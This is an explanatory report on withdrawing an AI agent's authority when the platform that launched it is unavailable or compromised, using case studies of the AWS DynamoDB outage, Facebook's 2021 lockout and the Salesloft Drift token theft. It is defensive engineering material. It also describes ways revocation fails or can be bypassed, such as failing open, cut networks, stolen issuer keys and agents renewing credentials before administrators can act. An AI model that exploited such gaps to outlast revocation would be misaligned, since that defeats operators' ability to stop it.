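# Revoking AI agents when the platform that launched them is unavailable

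## What revoking an AI agent means and what it depends on

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that acts in other computer systems, for example by placing orders, editing records, sending messages or moving money. Those systems let it in because it carries credentials, which work roughly like a key card. Revoking an agent means withdrawing its authority so that services stop accepting its requests. The reason may be routine, such as a finished task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists more urgent triggers, including leaked credentials, abnormal patterns of calls, and prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent reads.

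The originating platform, the system that launched an agent, normally manages the agent's identity, credentials and shutdown, so it is the usual place to revoke the agent. If the platform fails, the agent's credentials may keep working at other companies' services after the usual way of withdrawing them has stopped working. An out-of-band path is a second way to revoke the agent, without using the platform's network, login, keys or staff tools. What this path must include depends on how services check credentials.

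### A purchasing agent and one of its requests

Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent that buys spare parts. At 10:00 the platform gives it an access token, a credential that the agent presents with each request and that expires after 60 minutes. The platform also gives it a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to get new access tokens. The agent has started two sub-agents, one to collect quotes and one to place repeat orders, each with its own access token.

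These tokens follow OAuth 2.0, the standard for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it anyone's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) calls the program the client, the system that creates tokens the authorization server, and the service that accepts them the resource server. This report calls the last two the issuer, which creates and signs a credential, and the verifier, which decides whether to accept it. An agent fits the client's role well enough. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, finds that existing OAuth frameworks work well inside one organisation but may fall short when agents work unattended or across several organisations.

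At 10:05 the agent sends an order for twelve bearings, with its access token attached, to an ordering gateway, a server that sits between the agent and the suppliers and payment system. The gateway is the verifier. It checks that the token comes from an issuer it recognises, has not expired, and has permissions that cover orders. Then it passes the order to the supplier and queues the payment for the 18:00 payment run. The shipment and the money leaving the account are effects, changes in the outside world that a request causes.

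The access token expires at 11:00. The agent sends its refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token, valid until noon. Hardt specifies that clients never send refresh tokens to a verifier such as the gateway, so only the issuer can block one.

Suppose that at 10:10 somebody notices the agent buying parts for machines the factory does not own, and decides to revoke it. The revocation window is the time between that decision and the last action the agent can complete.

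### Two ways to check a token

Some tokens are signed by the issuer, and a gateway that keeps a copy of the issuer's public key can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. Other tokens are only reference numbers, which the gateway has to send to the issuer to find out what they stand for. A gateway can also query the issuer about a signed token if the gateway's owner wants more current information than the signature gives.

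*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised how a gateway checks with the issuer whether a token is still active. The gateway sends the token and its own credentials over an encrypted connection, and the issuer's reply includes an "active" field set to true or false. Customers of the identity company Okta can check tokens locally or query the issuer remotely. Okta's *Validate Access Tokens* recommends the remote query, which is slower, to developers who want a guarantee that nobody has revoked the token.

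The local check cannot detect revocation, because revocation changes a record at the issuer but not the token's signature or expiry time. Developers do run into this problem. *Inactive token still works*, a thread on Okta's developer forum, explains that local validation treats a revoked token as valid until it expires. For tokens that a receiver validates entirely offline, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation as "extremely hard or even impossible". That is right about the individual token, though its expiry time still limits the damage.

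Let T be the time left on the access token when somebody decides to revoke it, 50 minutes in the example. A gateway that checks tokens locally may accept new requests for up to T. A gateway that queries the issuer stops accepting them as soon as the issuer has recorded the revocation, unless it caches replies to save traffic, which Richer allows. With a cache lifetime of c, the gateway can rely on an outdated reply that the token is active for up to c or T, whichever is shorter, because no gateway may cache a reply past the token's stated expiry. Caching replies for five minutes therefore allows up to five more minutes of orders. Time is an imperfect measure of the harm a fast agent can do, and South suggests also limiting the number of operations a credential permits. If the gateway keeps count, a limit of ten orders holds however late the revocation arrives.

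If the issuer does not respond, the gateway that checks locally carries on as before until 11:00. The gateway that queries the issuer must follow a rule its owner chose in advance. It can fail open, which means accepting requests when a credential's current status cannot be learned, or fail closed, which means refusing them. Richer covers a related case, in which the issuer is reachable but cannot determine a token's state, and says the issuer should then report the token as inactive. In Envoy, a widely used open-source gateway, the failure_mode_allow setting controls whether the gateway fails open or closed. Envoy's *External Authorization* explains that when the authorization service is unavailable, "true" lets a request through and "false", the default, denies it.

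For the manufacturer, failing open means that the agent can keep buying the wrong parts while the issuer isn't responding. Anyone who can cut the gateway off from the issuer can also keep a revoked token in use. Failing closed stops the agent, but it also stops every properly behaved agent that uses the same issuer, and a production line may stand still for lack of a bearing. A gateway could combine the two rules by failing open for reading a parts catalogue and closed for payments, which is probably the sensible arrangement here.

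### The standard revocation request

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), or RFC 7009, defines the usual way to revoke an OAuth token. The client sends the token to a revocation address at the issuer and proves its identity. The issuer checks that proof, confirms that the token belongs to the client, and invalidates the token. Status code 200 means success, while 503 means the service is unavailable, in which case the client must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

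The ordering gateway's owner cannot use this request, because the tokens belong to the manufacturer's agent and the issuer will refuse anybody else. Lodderstedt and colleagues require issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. If an issuer cannot revoke access tokens, revoking the purchasing agent's refresh token at 10:10 leaves its access token working until 11:00. Even a successful revocation may take time to reach all of the issuer's servers. A 200 response does not prove that a token was revoked, since the issuer also returns it for a token it does not recognise.

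Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the revocation request for routine cleanup, such as when a person logs out or uninstalls an app, so none of this is a defect. They state that the specification in general does not aim to counter token theft and abuse, but security teams have since used the request in emergencies.

The existing revocation request also works on one token at a time. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) points out that sub-agents' tokens therefore stay valid after the main agent has lost its own. It proposes a request that names the agent and covers everything that agent has delegated to. In its worked example, one command revokes an agent, three sub-agents and fifteen tokens. The proposal was an individual draft with its security section still marked "TBD", and it lapsed in October 2026. The new request still goes to the issuer, so like the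 existing one, it fails if the issuer is down.

### Five acts that pass for revocation

People say that they have "shut down" an agent when they have done any of five different things.

An administrator might stop the purchasing agent's process, meaning the running program, so that the agent makes no more requests. Its sub-agents are separate programs and keep running, a thief with a copy of the access token can still use it, and the payment stays in the queue.

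Cancelling the task is a gentler way to stop an agent, but it gives less assurance that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancellation is cooperative in both the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. An acknowledgement shows that some endpoint accepted or attempted the cancellation, but the underlying work may continue.

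Disabling an agent's identity means disabling its account, so that the issuer grants it no new credentials. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving the account four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that nobody confuses revocation with deletion and loses the audit record. South worries that a compromised agent may keep its registration and trust relationships if only its credentials are revoked, and so remain a dormant threat. Both concerns are reasons to treat disabling the account and revoking the credentials as separate tasks. Disabling the account doesn't stop a gateway that checks signatures locally from accepting the agent's existing credentials, because the gateway never checks the account. If only the credentials are revoked, the agent can use its live account to request new tokens.

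The fourth act is to revoke the credential. The fifth is to prevent the effect itself, for instance by refusing a payment at the moment it would leave the account. A checkpoint that does this is an effect gate. It sits outside the agent's software and must allow each effect before it can happen.

Zhu and Wang give a case in which cancelling the task, revoking the credential and stopping the process together fail to prevent an action. An agent's work has left a message in a durable queue. The controller receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the initiating token and sees the process exit. A remote worker then picks up the message and carries out the action, because the queue had accepted it before any of these steps. The manufacturer's payment is in the same position. Its tokens expire by 11:00 if nobody can renew them, but the money still leaves at 18:00 unless something checks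 the agent's authority again at that point. The window is therefore 50 minutes if measured to the last token's expiry, but seven hours and 50 minutes if measured to the last effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) likewise treats the issuer's record, the delivery of the message, enforcement at the gateway and the prevented effect as distinct facts, each needing its own evidence.

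### Four ways a platform becomes unavailable

Engineers divide large systems into a control plane, which changes settings and permissions, and a data plane, which carries ordinary requests. *Control planes and data planes*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a router, whose data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. Revocation belongs to the control plane. AWS's *Appendix A* lists creating a role, attaching a policy and changing a password as control-plane operations in the company's own identity service.

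Well-designed systems let the control plane and the data plane fail separately. AWS's *Static stability* argues that control planes are statistically more likely to fail, so the data plane should keep its existing state and continue to work when they do. This is useful for a shop or a hospital, but the existing state includes any permission that someone is trying to withdraw, so the data plane continues to honor it.

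"Unavailable" covers four situations, each with a different outcome for the purchasing agent. The table shows what happens if the agent itself is still running, its access token expires at 11:00, and somebody tries to revoke both of its tokens at 10:10.

| Situation | The revocation command | Gateway that checks locally | Gateway that queries the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform is down | Gets no answer, or a 503 | Accepts until 11:00; the agent cannot refresh | Gets no answer; fails open or closed |
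| The platform is compromised | An intruder can block it, or confirm it and do nothing | Accepts until 11:00, then accepts any new token the intruder issues | Gets "active" for as long as the intruder wishes |
| Administrators cannot log in | Nobody can send it | Accepts; the agent refreshes every hour | Gets "active", which matches the issuer's records |
| The network between platform and gateway is cut | The issuer records it | Accepts until 11:00; the issuer refuses to refresh | Gets no answer; fails open or closed |

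A complete outage is less dangerous than a lockout, at least where tokens are short-lived. The issuer cannot renew tokens while it is down, so the agent loses its authority within the hour. In a lockout, administrators cannot log in, as happened during an outage at AWS, but the issuer may still be working and renew the agent's token every hour. A complete outage still carries a risk, because the refresh token remains valid afterward. An agent that lost access during the outage can regain it when the platform recovers, unless someone sends the revocation again.

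A cut network is also deceptive because the issuer has recorded the revocation and the administrator has seen an HTTP 200 response, but the gateway has not received the revocation. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can deliver a revocation to an unreachable gateway, and that limit applies to out-of-band paths too. If nothing can reach the gateway, its behaviour depends on rules installed beforehand.

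In three of these situations, the issuer either does not reply or sends replies that have not been falsified. If the platform is compromised, an intruder can send false replies. Richer notes that verifiers rely on the issuer to determine the state of a token and may make a wrong security decision if the issuer skips a check. An intruder who controls the issuer can skip every check. The replies still arrive on time and over the proper connection, and with the issuer's signing key the intruder can make new tokens that pass every local test. Failing closed does not help because the verifier detects no failure.

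Waiting works well when the platform has simply gone silent, and some designs depend on it. The platform sends a heartbeat, a small signed message at regular intervals to show that authority continues, and the agent's authority lapses when the messages stop. Waiting doesn't help when an intruder has the key, because the intruder can go on sending heartbeats. The verifier then has to stop accepting the issuer altogether or refuse particular agents whatever the issuer reports. Somebody on the receiving side has to make that decision, as the services that received tokens from the sales-chat product Drift did after its breach. Rejecting the issuer's key also shuts out every legitimate agent that depends on it.

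### What a revocation command needs

For the manufacturer's command to take effect at 10:10, five things have to be in place.

Someone must have the authority to stop the purchases, and the gateway's owner must already recognise that authority. A role recorded only in the platform's staff directory is of little use when nobody can open the directory. That person also needs a login. Many companies route every login through one identity provider, so an emergency console that relies on the same provider fails when it does. The console needs a network route to the verifier, and the command needs a signing key or some other secret that proves where it came from. If the gateway accepts only commands signed with the issuer's key, that key will be unavailable during an outage and held by an attacker after a breach.

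The fifth requirement, a verifier that can receive and apply revocations, is the easiest to overlook. A gateway that checks only a signature and an expiry time cannot act on a revocation. To do so, it needs a list of tokens or agents to refuse, a way to receive changes to that list, and code that checks the list on each request. The manufacturer cannot add these at 10:10, so they must already be in place.

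An out-of-band path shares none of the five with the platform. The United States government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *SC 37*, lists a physically separate network, local access without any network, and the postal service as out-of-band. The test is that compromising the ordinary channel does not affect the other one. For the purchasing agent, both paths use the same gateway, because the gateway must refuse the agent. But the address from which the gateway receives the command and the key it uses to check the command must be separate.

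South uses "out-of-band" in a weaker sense to describe Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a method in which an agent asks for approval and its user answers on another device. The exchange is separate from the agent's own session, but the request and the approval still pass through the issuer, so the method cannot bypass a failed platform.

The manufacturer's version could be simple. A duty manager keeps a laptop with a mobile connection and, in a safe, a hardware key whose matching public key is already installed at the gateway. The manager sends a command for the gateway to refuse the purchasing agent and its two sub-agents and hold any payments they have queued. The command should identify the agents by name or number and omit their tokens. A standard revocation request contains the token itself, and Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that a counterfeit revocation address could collect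 valid tokens from people trying to cancel them. The hardware key is also a risk, because whoever holds it can halt the factory's purchasing. If the gateway accepts the key only for refusals, a thief cannot use it to place orders.

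## Outages at AWS and Facebook that locked administrators out

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in one database service stopped many AWS customers from signing in to the accounts where they manage their machines and permissions, but the machines kept running. In October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost contact with their data centres, and their emergency network failed along with the main one. These outages show how people can lose the means of withdrawing authority while the programs that hold it continue to run, though neither is a documented case of an AI agent causing harm.

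### What failed at AWS, and when

AWS divides its data centres into Regions, which it isolates from one another so that a fault in one should not spread. The outage began in the Northern Virginia Region with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of a program were updating DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. One had fallen behind and overwrote a new list of server addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list during a routine clean-up. From 11:48 PM Pacific time, the entry for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia was empty, and no new connections could be opened through it. Engineers had to intervene manually, and they had restored all the DNS records by 2:25 AM.

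The fault spread to services an administrator would need to stop an agent. Identity and Access Management (IAM) holds a customer's users and permissions, the Security Token Service (STS) issues temporary credentials, and EC2 rents out virtual machines. All times in the table are Pacific.

| Function | Period of errors or failure | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in to the console, AWS's management website | 11:51 PM to 1:25 AM | Northern Virginia for IAM users and single sign-on; other Regions for root (account-owner) logins and some company logins |
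| Getting credentials from STS | 11:51 PM to 1:19 AM, then 8:31 to 9:59 AM | Northern Virginia |
| Looking up a user's groups in IAM | 11:47 PM to 1:20 AM | Every Region, for customers of the Redshift data warehouse |
| Opening or reading a support case | 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM | The support website and its programming interface |
| Shutting down or restarting a machine | Spreading from 11:48 PM, over by 5:28 AM | Northern Virginia |
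| Launching a machine | 11:48 PM to 1:50 PM | Northern Virginia |

AWS does not separately report when changes to permissions were failing, though these changes matter most for revocation. Redshift could not use IAM until 1:20 AM, so changes probably failed until about then. But at 2:01 AM, AWS was still warning customers that IAM updates might not be working, according to a notice that the cloud-security company Wiz (2025) copied to its status page. An administrator could not have counted on removing a permission before the database recovered.

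Stopping the agent's machine would have been no easier. Virtual machines already running on EC2 stayed healthy throughout the outage. The software that manages EC2's physical servers holds a lease on each one and checks in every few minutes to keep it, and those checks needed DynamoDB. Once a server's lease lapsed, AWS could not change the state of its virtual machines until the server had a new lease. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed leases at once that the attempts timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and the last leases came back three hours after DynamoDB did.

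An administrator in this position might have asked AWS for help, but the support system was turning away legitimate customers. It had moved to another Region, as AWS had planned, and a second system that supplies account details then began sending it invalid answers. AWS had designed the support system to carry on if requests to the second system failed, but not if they returned wrong answers. The cause was an ordinary fault, though an intruder who controls an issuer can defeat a fail-closed gateway in the same way, by sending it wrong answers.

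The outage also affected tools from other vendors. Wiz reported at 12:19 AM that customers could not log in to its service in Northern Virginia. DataRobot (2025), which sells a platform for building and running AI systems, reported degraded performance and intermittent connections. A company that ran its agents on DataRobot and monitored them with Wiz would have depended on the same AWS Region for both.

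### How AWS cuts off a temporary credential

An agent on AWS normally works under a role, a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time. STS gives the agent a temporary credential, which serves the same purpose as the access token in the purchasing example. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, the credential lasts between 15 minutes and 12 hours, with a default of one hour. If a program uses one role's credential to take on a second role, as a sub-agent might, the new credential lasts an hour at most. AWS's computing services automatically renew credentials for the programs they run, so expiry limits the damage from an agent running there only if renewal also stops.

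AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke a temporary credential once the Security Token Service (STS) has issued it. But AWS checks the credential's permissions at every request, so an administrator can withdraw its authority by changing those permissions. The credential remains valid, but AWS denies requests made with it.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes the console's "Revoke active sessions" button, which attaches a policy to the role denying every action to credentials issued before a set time. IAM sets that time about 30 seconds ahead to cover credentials issued while the policy is still spreading to other Regions. The administrator needs the PutRolePolicy permission, and everyone who shares the role loses access.

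Revoking existing sessions works better for people than for agents. A person whose session ends has to log in again, and the company can refuse. An agent's software requests a new credential automatically, and the ban doesn't cover credentials issued after the administrator presses the button. The administrator must also remove the role's permissions or stop the agent from assuming the role. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* also tells customers to change the permissions, and warns that a change may take a few minutes to take effect.

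That guide also describes a more precise tool, a label called a source identity that whoever starts a session can attach to it. Nobody can change the label afterwards, and it carries over to any further role the session takes on. If a platform gave each agent its own label, one rule could deny access to the agent and every sub-agent using credentials derived from the agent's, without affecting other users of the role. Chen and Su's proposal for OAuth has a similar aim, but AWS customers can already do this if they label the session when it starts.

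Changes to IAM settings go through IAM's control plane, and AWS runs only one for all its commercial Regions, in Northern Virginia. Each Region checks requests against a read-only copy of the settings and keeps using that copy if it loses contact with Northern Virginia. Administrators may then be unable to remove a permission, yet programs can still get new temporary credentials from STS in their own Region for at least 24 hours. Long-term access keys keep working indefinitely.

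A company can ban an agent with a policy for all its accounts, set through AWS Organizations, but AWS's *Global services* shows that Organizations also has its control plane in Northern Virginia. The company could instead attach a policy to the resource the agent uses, such as a storage bucket, but the same document shows that changing a bucket's policy depends on that Region even when the bucket is elsewhere. Changing the user's record at the company's identity provider doesn't help either, because, as AWS points out, sessions already under way on AWS continue.

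### The purchasing agent on the night of the outage

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent had been running on AWS. It obtained a one-hour credential at 11:30 PM, and at 11:55 PM someone decided to revoke it.

If the agent ran in Northern Virginia, it kept its authority until 12:30 AM and then had to renew it through STS, which was returning errors. If every attempt to renew failed, the revocation window was 35 minutes and closed without anyone acting. But AWS reports errors and delays, so one attempt may have succeeded. STS recovered at 1:19 AM, six minutes before console sign-in, so an agent that kept trying could have been buying parts again before its administrator could log in.

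An agent running in Oregon, where AWS reports no trouble with STS, would have kept its authority longer than one in the affected Region. It would have renewed its credential at 12:30 AM and again an hour later. An administrator using the root login and the global sign-in address got errors until 1:25 AM. If the administrator then denied the role immediately, the agent would have kept its authority for about 90 minutes, plus a few minutes for the change to reach Oregon. If IAM updates were still failing at 2:01 AM, as AWS's notice suggested, the agent would have kept it for more than two hours.

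These figures depend heavily on how long the credential lasts. With a 12-hour credential, the agent in Northern Virginia would have had authority until 11:30 the next morning without contacting STS. An agent may also keep using a credential past its stated expiry, because AWS's software development kit for the Rust programming language tries to extend the life of a machine's credentials when the credential service is unavailable. The extension happens on the agent's side, so a service may still refuse the old credential, but a company that relies on expiry to stop an agent should check what its software does.

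### Redshift and the cost of failing closed

The outage also caused the opposite failure, in which programs that nobody wanted to stop lost their authority. Redshift runs each customer's data warehouse on a cluster of machines whose credentials need regular renewal. During the outage, some credentials expired without being replaced. Redshift's automation then tried to move the clusters to new EC2 machines, but EC2 could not launch them. The clusters got stuck in a "modifying" state, and customers could not query their data.

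Most of Redshift was working again by 2:21 AM. Engineers stopped the queue of replacements from growing at 6:45 AM, and new machines began to launch at 2:46 PM. AWS operators restored the last affected clusters by 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 26 hours after the repair to DynamoDB's addresses. AWS does not say how many clusters or customers were affected.

The same risk applies to any design in which authority expires unless renewed, including the heartbeat designs discussed later. But most of the delay came from what the automation did after the credentials expired. If the clusters had waited and asked again, they might have resumed as soon as new credentials were available. An agent that loses its authority could pause and keep its work, so that a false alarm delays it by an hour rather than a day.

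A second Redshift problem affected every Region. Before running a query for an IAM user, Redshift looked up the user's groups through IAM in Northern Virginia, so from 11:47 PM to 1:20 AM customers in other Regions could not run queries with IAM user credentials. AWS calls this a defect. Customers using local accounts, which Redshift stores itself, were unaffected. An agent with a local account would have kept its access, but an administrator with a local account could also have removed the agent from Redshift without IAM.

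### Facebook's lockout

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 lasted about six hours, according to APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes*. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected the entire backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

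An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries for its services, and each site withdraws its address from the internet's routing system if it loses contact with the data centres. This works when a single site is faulty, because traffic goes to the others. This time every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their addresses. The DNS servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer reach them to look up Facebook's addresses.

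Both the company network that Facebook's engineers normally use to reach the data centres and the out-of-band network for emergencies were down. Many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS, so they failed too. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that staff lost company email and internal messaging, and could not get into their offices because their digital badges stopped working.

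Facebook does not explain why the out-of-band network failed. It may have shared cables, routers, a login system or DNS with the main network, and each of these would need a different repair. The failure still shows that a second network described as out-of-band can go down in the emergency it was built for.

Facebook eventually sent engineers to the data centres. It had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to alter even with physical access, so the engineers had to go through special access procedures before they could confirm the fault and restore the backbone. During that time, a program running inside one of those buildings could have kept working with nearby machines, and nobody outside could have sent it a command to stop.

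SiliconANGLE (2016) described Facebook's "Project Storm", in which about two dozen technical leaders prepared the engineering staff for the loss of whole data-centre regions. These drills helped during recovery. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and engineers knew from the drills how to bring the load back without causing new failures. But no drill had ever simulated the loss of the global backbone. When a drill removed one region, engineers could still work through the rest of the network, so they had not practised repairing the system while cut off from it.

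### Emergency accounts

A break-glass account is a login that a company sets up in advance and locks away for emergencies. AWS recommends giving it all its permissions, a password and access keys beforehand, then putting the details in a physical or virtual vault. If a company instead plans to add administrator permissions to an ordinary account during the emergency, it will need IAM's control plane to do so.

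An emergency account can rely on other components of the system that failed. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* describes two versions of emergency access, one with a separate IAM user for each emergency administrator and one with the root login of a special account. In October 2025, sign-in problems affected IAM users in Northern Virginia and root logins in other Regions. An IAM user might have been able to sign in through another Region's address, but AWS's IAM guidance warns that a break in communication between Regions may prevent people from completing a login with U2F, a standard for hardware security keys. Access keys used from the command line bypass the sign-in page.

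The emergency access guide also suggests handling emergency requests through the company's existing ticketing system and keeping the root password in a company vault with strong login controls. Both protect well against misuse, but staff are locked out again if they reach the ticketing system or the vault through the failed identity provider. AWS's *Break glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes an emergency route into EKS, a service for running packaged software, that needs no outside identity provider. It relies on STS, so it would have been unreliable in Northern Virginia at two points that night and morning.

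An emergency login also does not restore the ability to revoke an agent's access. An administrator who signed in to the Oregon region at midnight with valid credentials would still have had to send any permission change to Northern Virginia. The administrator could have stopped the agent's machine in Oregon, where AWS reports no trouble with EC2, but copies of the agent's credential held elsewhere would have kept working.

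A better option is for the company to write the rule before the emergency. AWS suggests using session tags, labels that a company's identity provider adds at login and that existing policies can check, to grant emergency permissions without changing any policy. The same method could withdraw them. If the agent gets its credentials through the identity provider, and its role works only for sessions with an "active" tag, the provider can leave the tag out at the next renewal. An agent with one-hour credentials would lose its permissions within the hour, with no change to IAM's settings. This gives the company a second way to revoke access when it can't change settings in AWS, but it doesn't work if the identity provider is down.

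### Regional endpoints

A regional endpoint is a network address for a service in one particular Region. Using one removes a dependency on Northern Virginia that a customer may not know about. Of the six major events that AWS summarised publicly between November 2020 and October 2025, five were in Northern Virginia, the Region with IAM's only commercial control plane. These events may not all have affected IAM, but an unintended dependency on that Region is still a risk.

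Until 2025, all requests to the global STS address went to Northern Virginia. In April of that year, AWS (2025) announced that it would answer them in the caller's own Region if that Region is enabled by default. AWS still sends a request to Northern Virginia if it comes from any other Region or if the caller uses a DNS service other than Amazon's. Two copies of the same agent, one on AWS in Oregon and one in the manufacturer's own building, could therefore use the same address but depend on different Regions.

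AWS has improved sign-in since the outage. In February 2026 it let customers copy Identity Center, its single sign-on service, to additional Regions, and in July AWS (2026) extended this to companies that keep their staff directory in Identity Center itself. Most functions in an additional Region are read-only, but administrators can revoke a user's session there. AWS's *Workforce access through an additional Region* confirms that they can do this when the primary Region is disrupted.

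That gives administrators a second way to revoke access, but it covers only the sessions of people who sign in through Identity Center, not an agent with its own IAM role. According to AWS, changes to group membership and new permission assignments still have to go through the primary Region, and a company that uses an outside identity provider also needs that provider to be working. Some providers can store only one return address for Identity Center, so an administrator would have to edit it during the outage.

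AWS also sells a traffic switch, Application Recovery Controller, that customers can operate while the product's own control plane is down. It keeps its settings on a cluster with addresses in five Regions. AWS tells customers to save those addresses in advance and use the command line, so that they don't have to look up the addresses or open the console. A company could put its agents' gateway behind such a switch and cut off traffic without changing IAM, though this would stop every agent that uses the gateway.

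### Separate networks

A separate network would have helped Facebook's engineers only if everything they needed to use it was also separate, including the DNS their tools relied on, the system that checked their logins and the locks on the doors to the equipment. A paper list of IP addresses removes the need for DNS, and a mechanical key can replace a badge. Similarly, the mobile connection on the manufacturer's emergency laptop is no use if the gateway's own internet connection runs through the failed platform.

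Facebook's engineers had to weigh this against security, since attackers can also use any emergency entrance. Facebook decided that stronger protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is reasonable for access that lets someone reconfigure the routers of a global network. The manufacturer can keep its refusal-only key somewhere easier to reach because that key is less dangerous.

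## The Salesloft Drift breach and revocation by the receiving services

Unlike the outages at AWS and Facebook, which took away the tools for withdrawing authority, the Drift breach involved an intruder. In August 2025, thieves used tokens they had stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and pass likely buyers to sales staff. Drift's owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that gave access to its customers' accounts at other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*, Drift could connect to 58 outside tools.

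Intruders got into Salesloft's account at GitHub, a site for storing program code, between March and June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. The tokens let them send requests directly to Salesforce, so switching off the chat agent would not have stopped them.

The purchasing agent in the earlier example got its tokens from its own platform, but Drift only stored tokens that other companies had issued. Salesforce issued the tokens for Salesforce accounts, and Google issued those for Google accounts. Each company also verified the tokens it issued, and the thieves had not broken into either company's systems. Salesforce could therefore cancel the tokens it had issued to Drift in its own records, without relying on Drift, but it could not cancel the ones Google had issued.

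### From the first theft to the last revocation

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the breach, dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce together revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens at Salesforce.

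The revocation on 20 August came too late for at least one victim. Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, found that a thief first entered its Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. The thief came back on four other days to count records, study how support staff handled cases and look up the limits on requests. On 17 August the thief exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the breach on 23 August, three days after the revocation. Nearly all the delay came before anyone decided to revoke access, and the revocation window was very short.

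Tokens for a separate connection, Drift Email, stayed active for longer. On 9 August, thieves used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August, 19 days after the misuse and eight days after the revocation at Salesforce. It revoked the tokens and switched off the connection between Workspace and Drift that day. Google had first reported, on information from Salesloft, that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. It now told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

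Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. CyberScoop reported that Google kept to that estimate after learning about the other connections. The figure is the best available, but it counts organisations the thieves may have reached, not confirmed thefts.

### How a service cuts off an application

A service that issued the tokens does not need to wait for a revocation request from the client, in this case Drift. It can cut off the application in five steps:

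1. Look up the application's client ID, the number under which it is registered, and find every customer that has granted it access.
2. Invalidate the access tokens and refresh tokens issued under that ID. In a similar breach in 2026, Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) found that the thief had used refresh tokens in some accounts, so waiting for access tokens to expire would not have been enough.
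3. Block the application from obtaining new tokens.
4. End any sessions that are already open. Huntress (2026), a security company that lost data in the same 2026 breach, warns that revoking a connection may not be sufficient by itself.
5. Let customers reconnect, with fresh authorisation, once the vendor has shown that its systems are clean.

Salesforce waited about a week between the second step and the third. On 20 August it invalidated Drift's tokens and removed Drift from its app store, but it did not block the connection until 27 August, according to CyberScoop, or 28 August, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Meanwhile, Salesloft was urging customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, without telling them that thieves had stolen tokens. Customers who followed this advice gave new tokens to a platform whose owner did not yet know how the thieves had got in. Larsen and colleagues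 do not report any theft with the new tokens, but blocking the connection first would have avoided the risk.

Three parties can order this kind of revocation. The service can do it for all its customers at once. A customer's administrator can do it for that customer's own account. In Salesforce, the setting is under "Connected Apps OAuth Usage", according to an automatically generated security brief (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). According to the brief, tokens may also persist in a customer's account after Salesforce has disabled an application, so an administrator should check. The vendor can ask for its own tokens to be revoked, as Salesloft did, but nobody should rely on that while an intruder may control the vendor's systems.

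Besides revoking tokens, Cloudflare's administrators on 25 August disabled the Drift user account, revoked its client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions from the company's systems.

API keys are harder for the issuing service to revoke. A customer creates a key at that service and pastes it into Drift, so the service may have no record that Drift holds a copy. Without that record, it cannot identify which keys to cancel. Salesloft told customers who had connected tools to Drift with API keys to revoke the keys themselves and create new ones.

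### The list of what to revoke

The stolen tokens also covered Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security. Each of these services, or its customers, had to learn of the breach and revoke the tokens. A company that had connected Drift to six services remained exposed until all six tokens were revoked, so its overall revocation window was the longest of the six. Standardised revocation signals between companies could speed up revocation, but only at services that accept them.

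To revoke all the access it has granted, a company needs a list of it. Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to review their connections on a settings page inside Drift. That was the quickest place to look, but it meant trusting the platform that the thieves had broken into. An intruder could remove entries from such a page, and an outage could make it unreachable.

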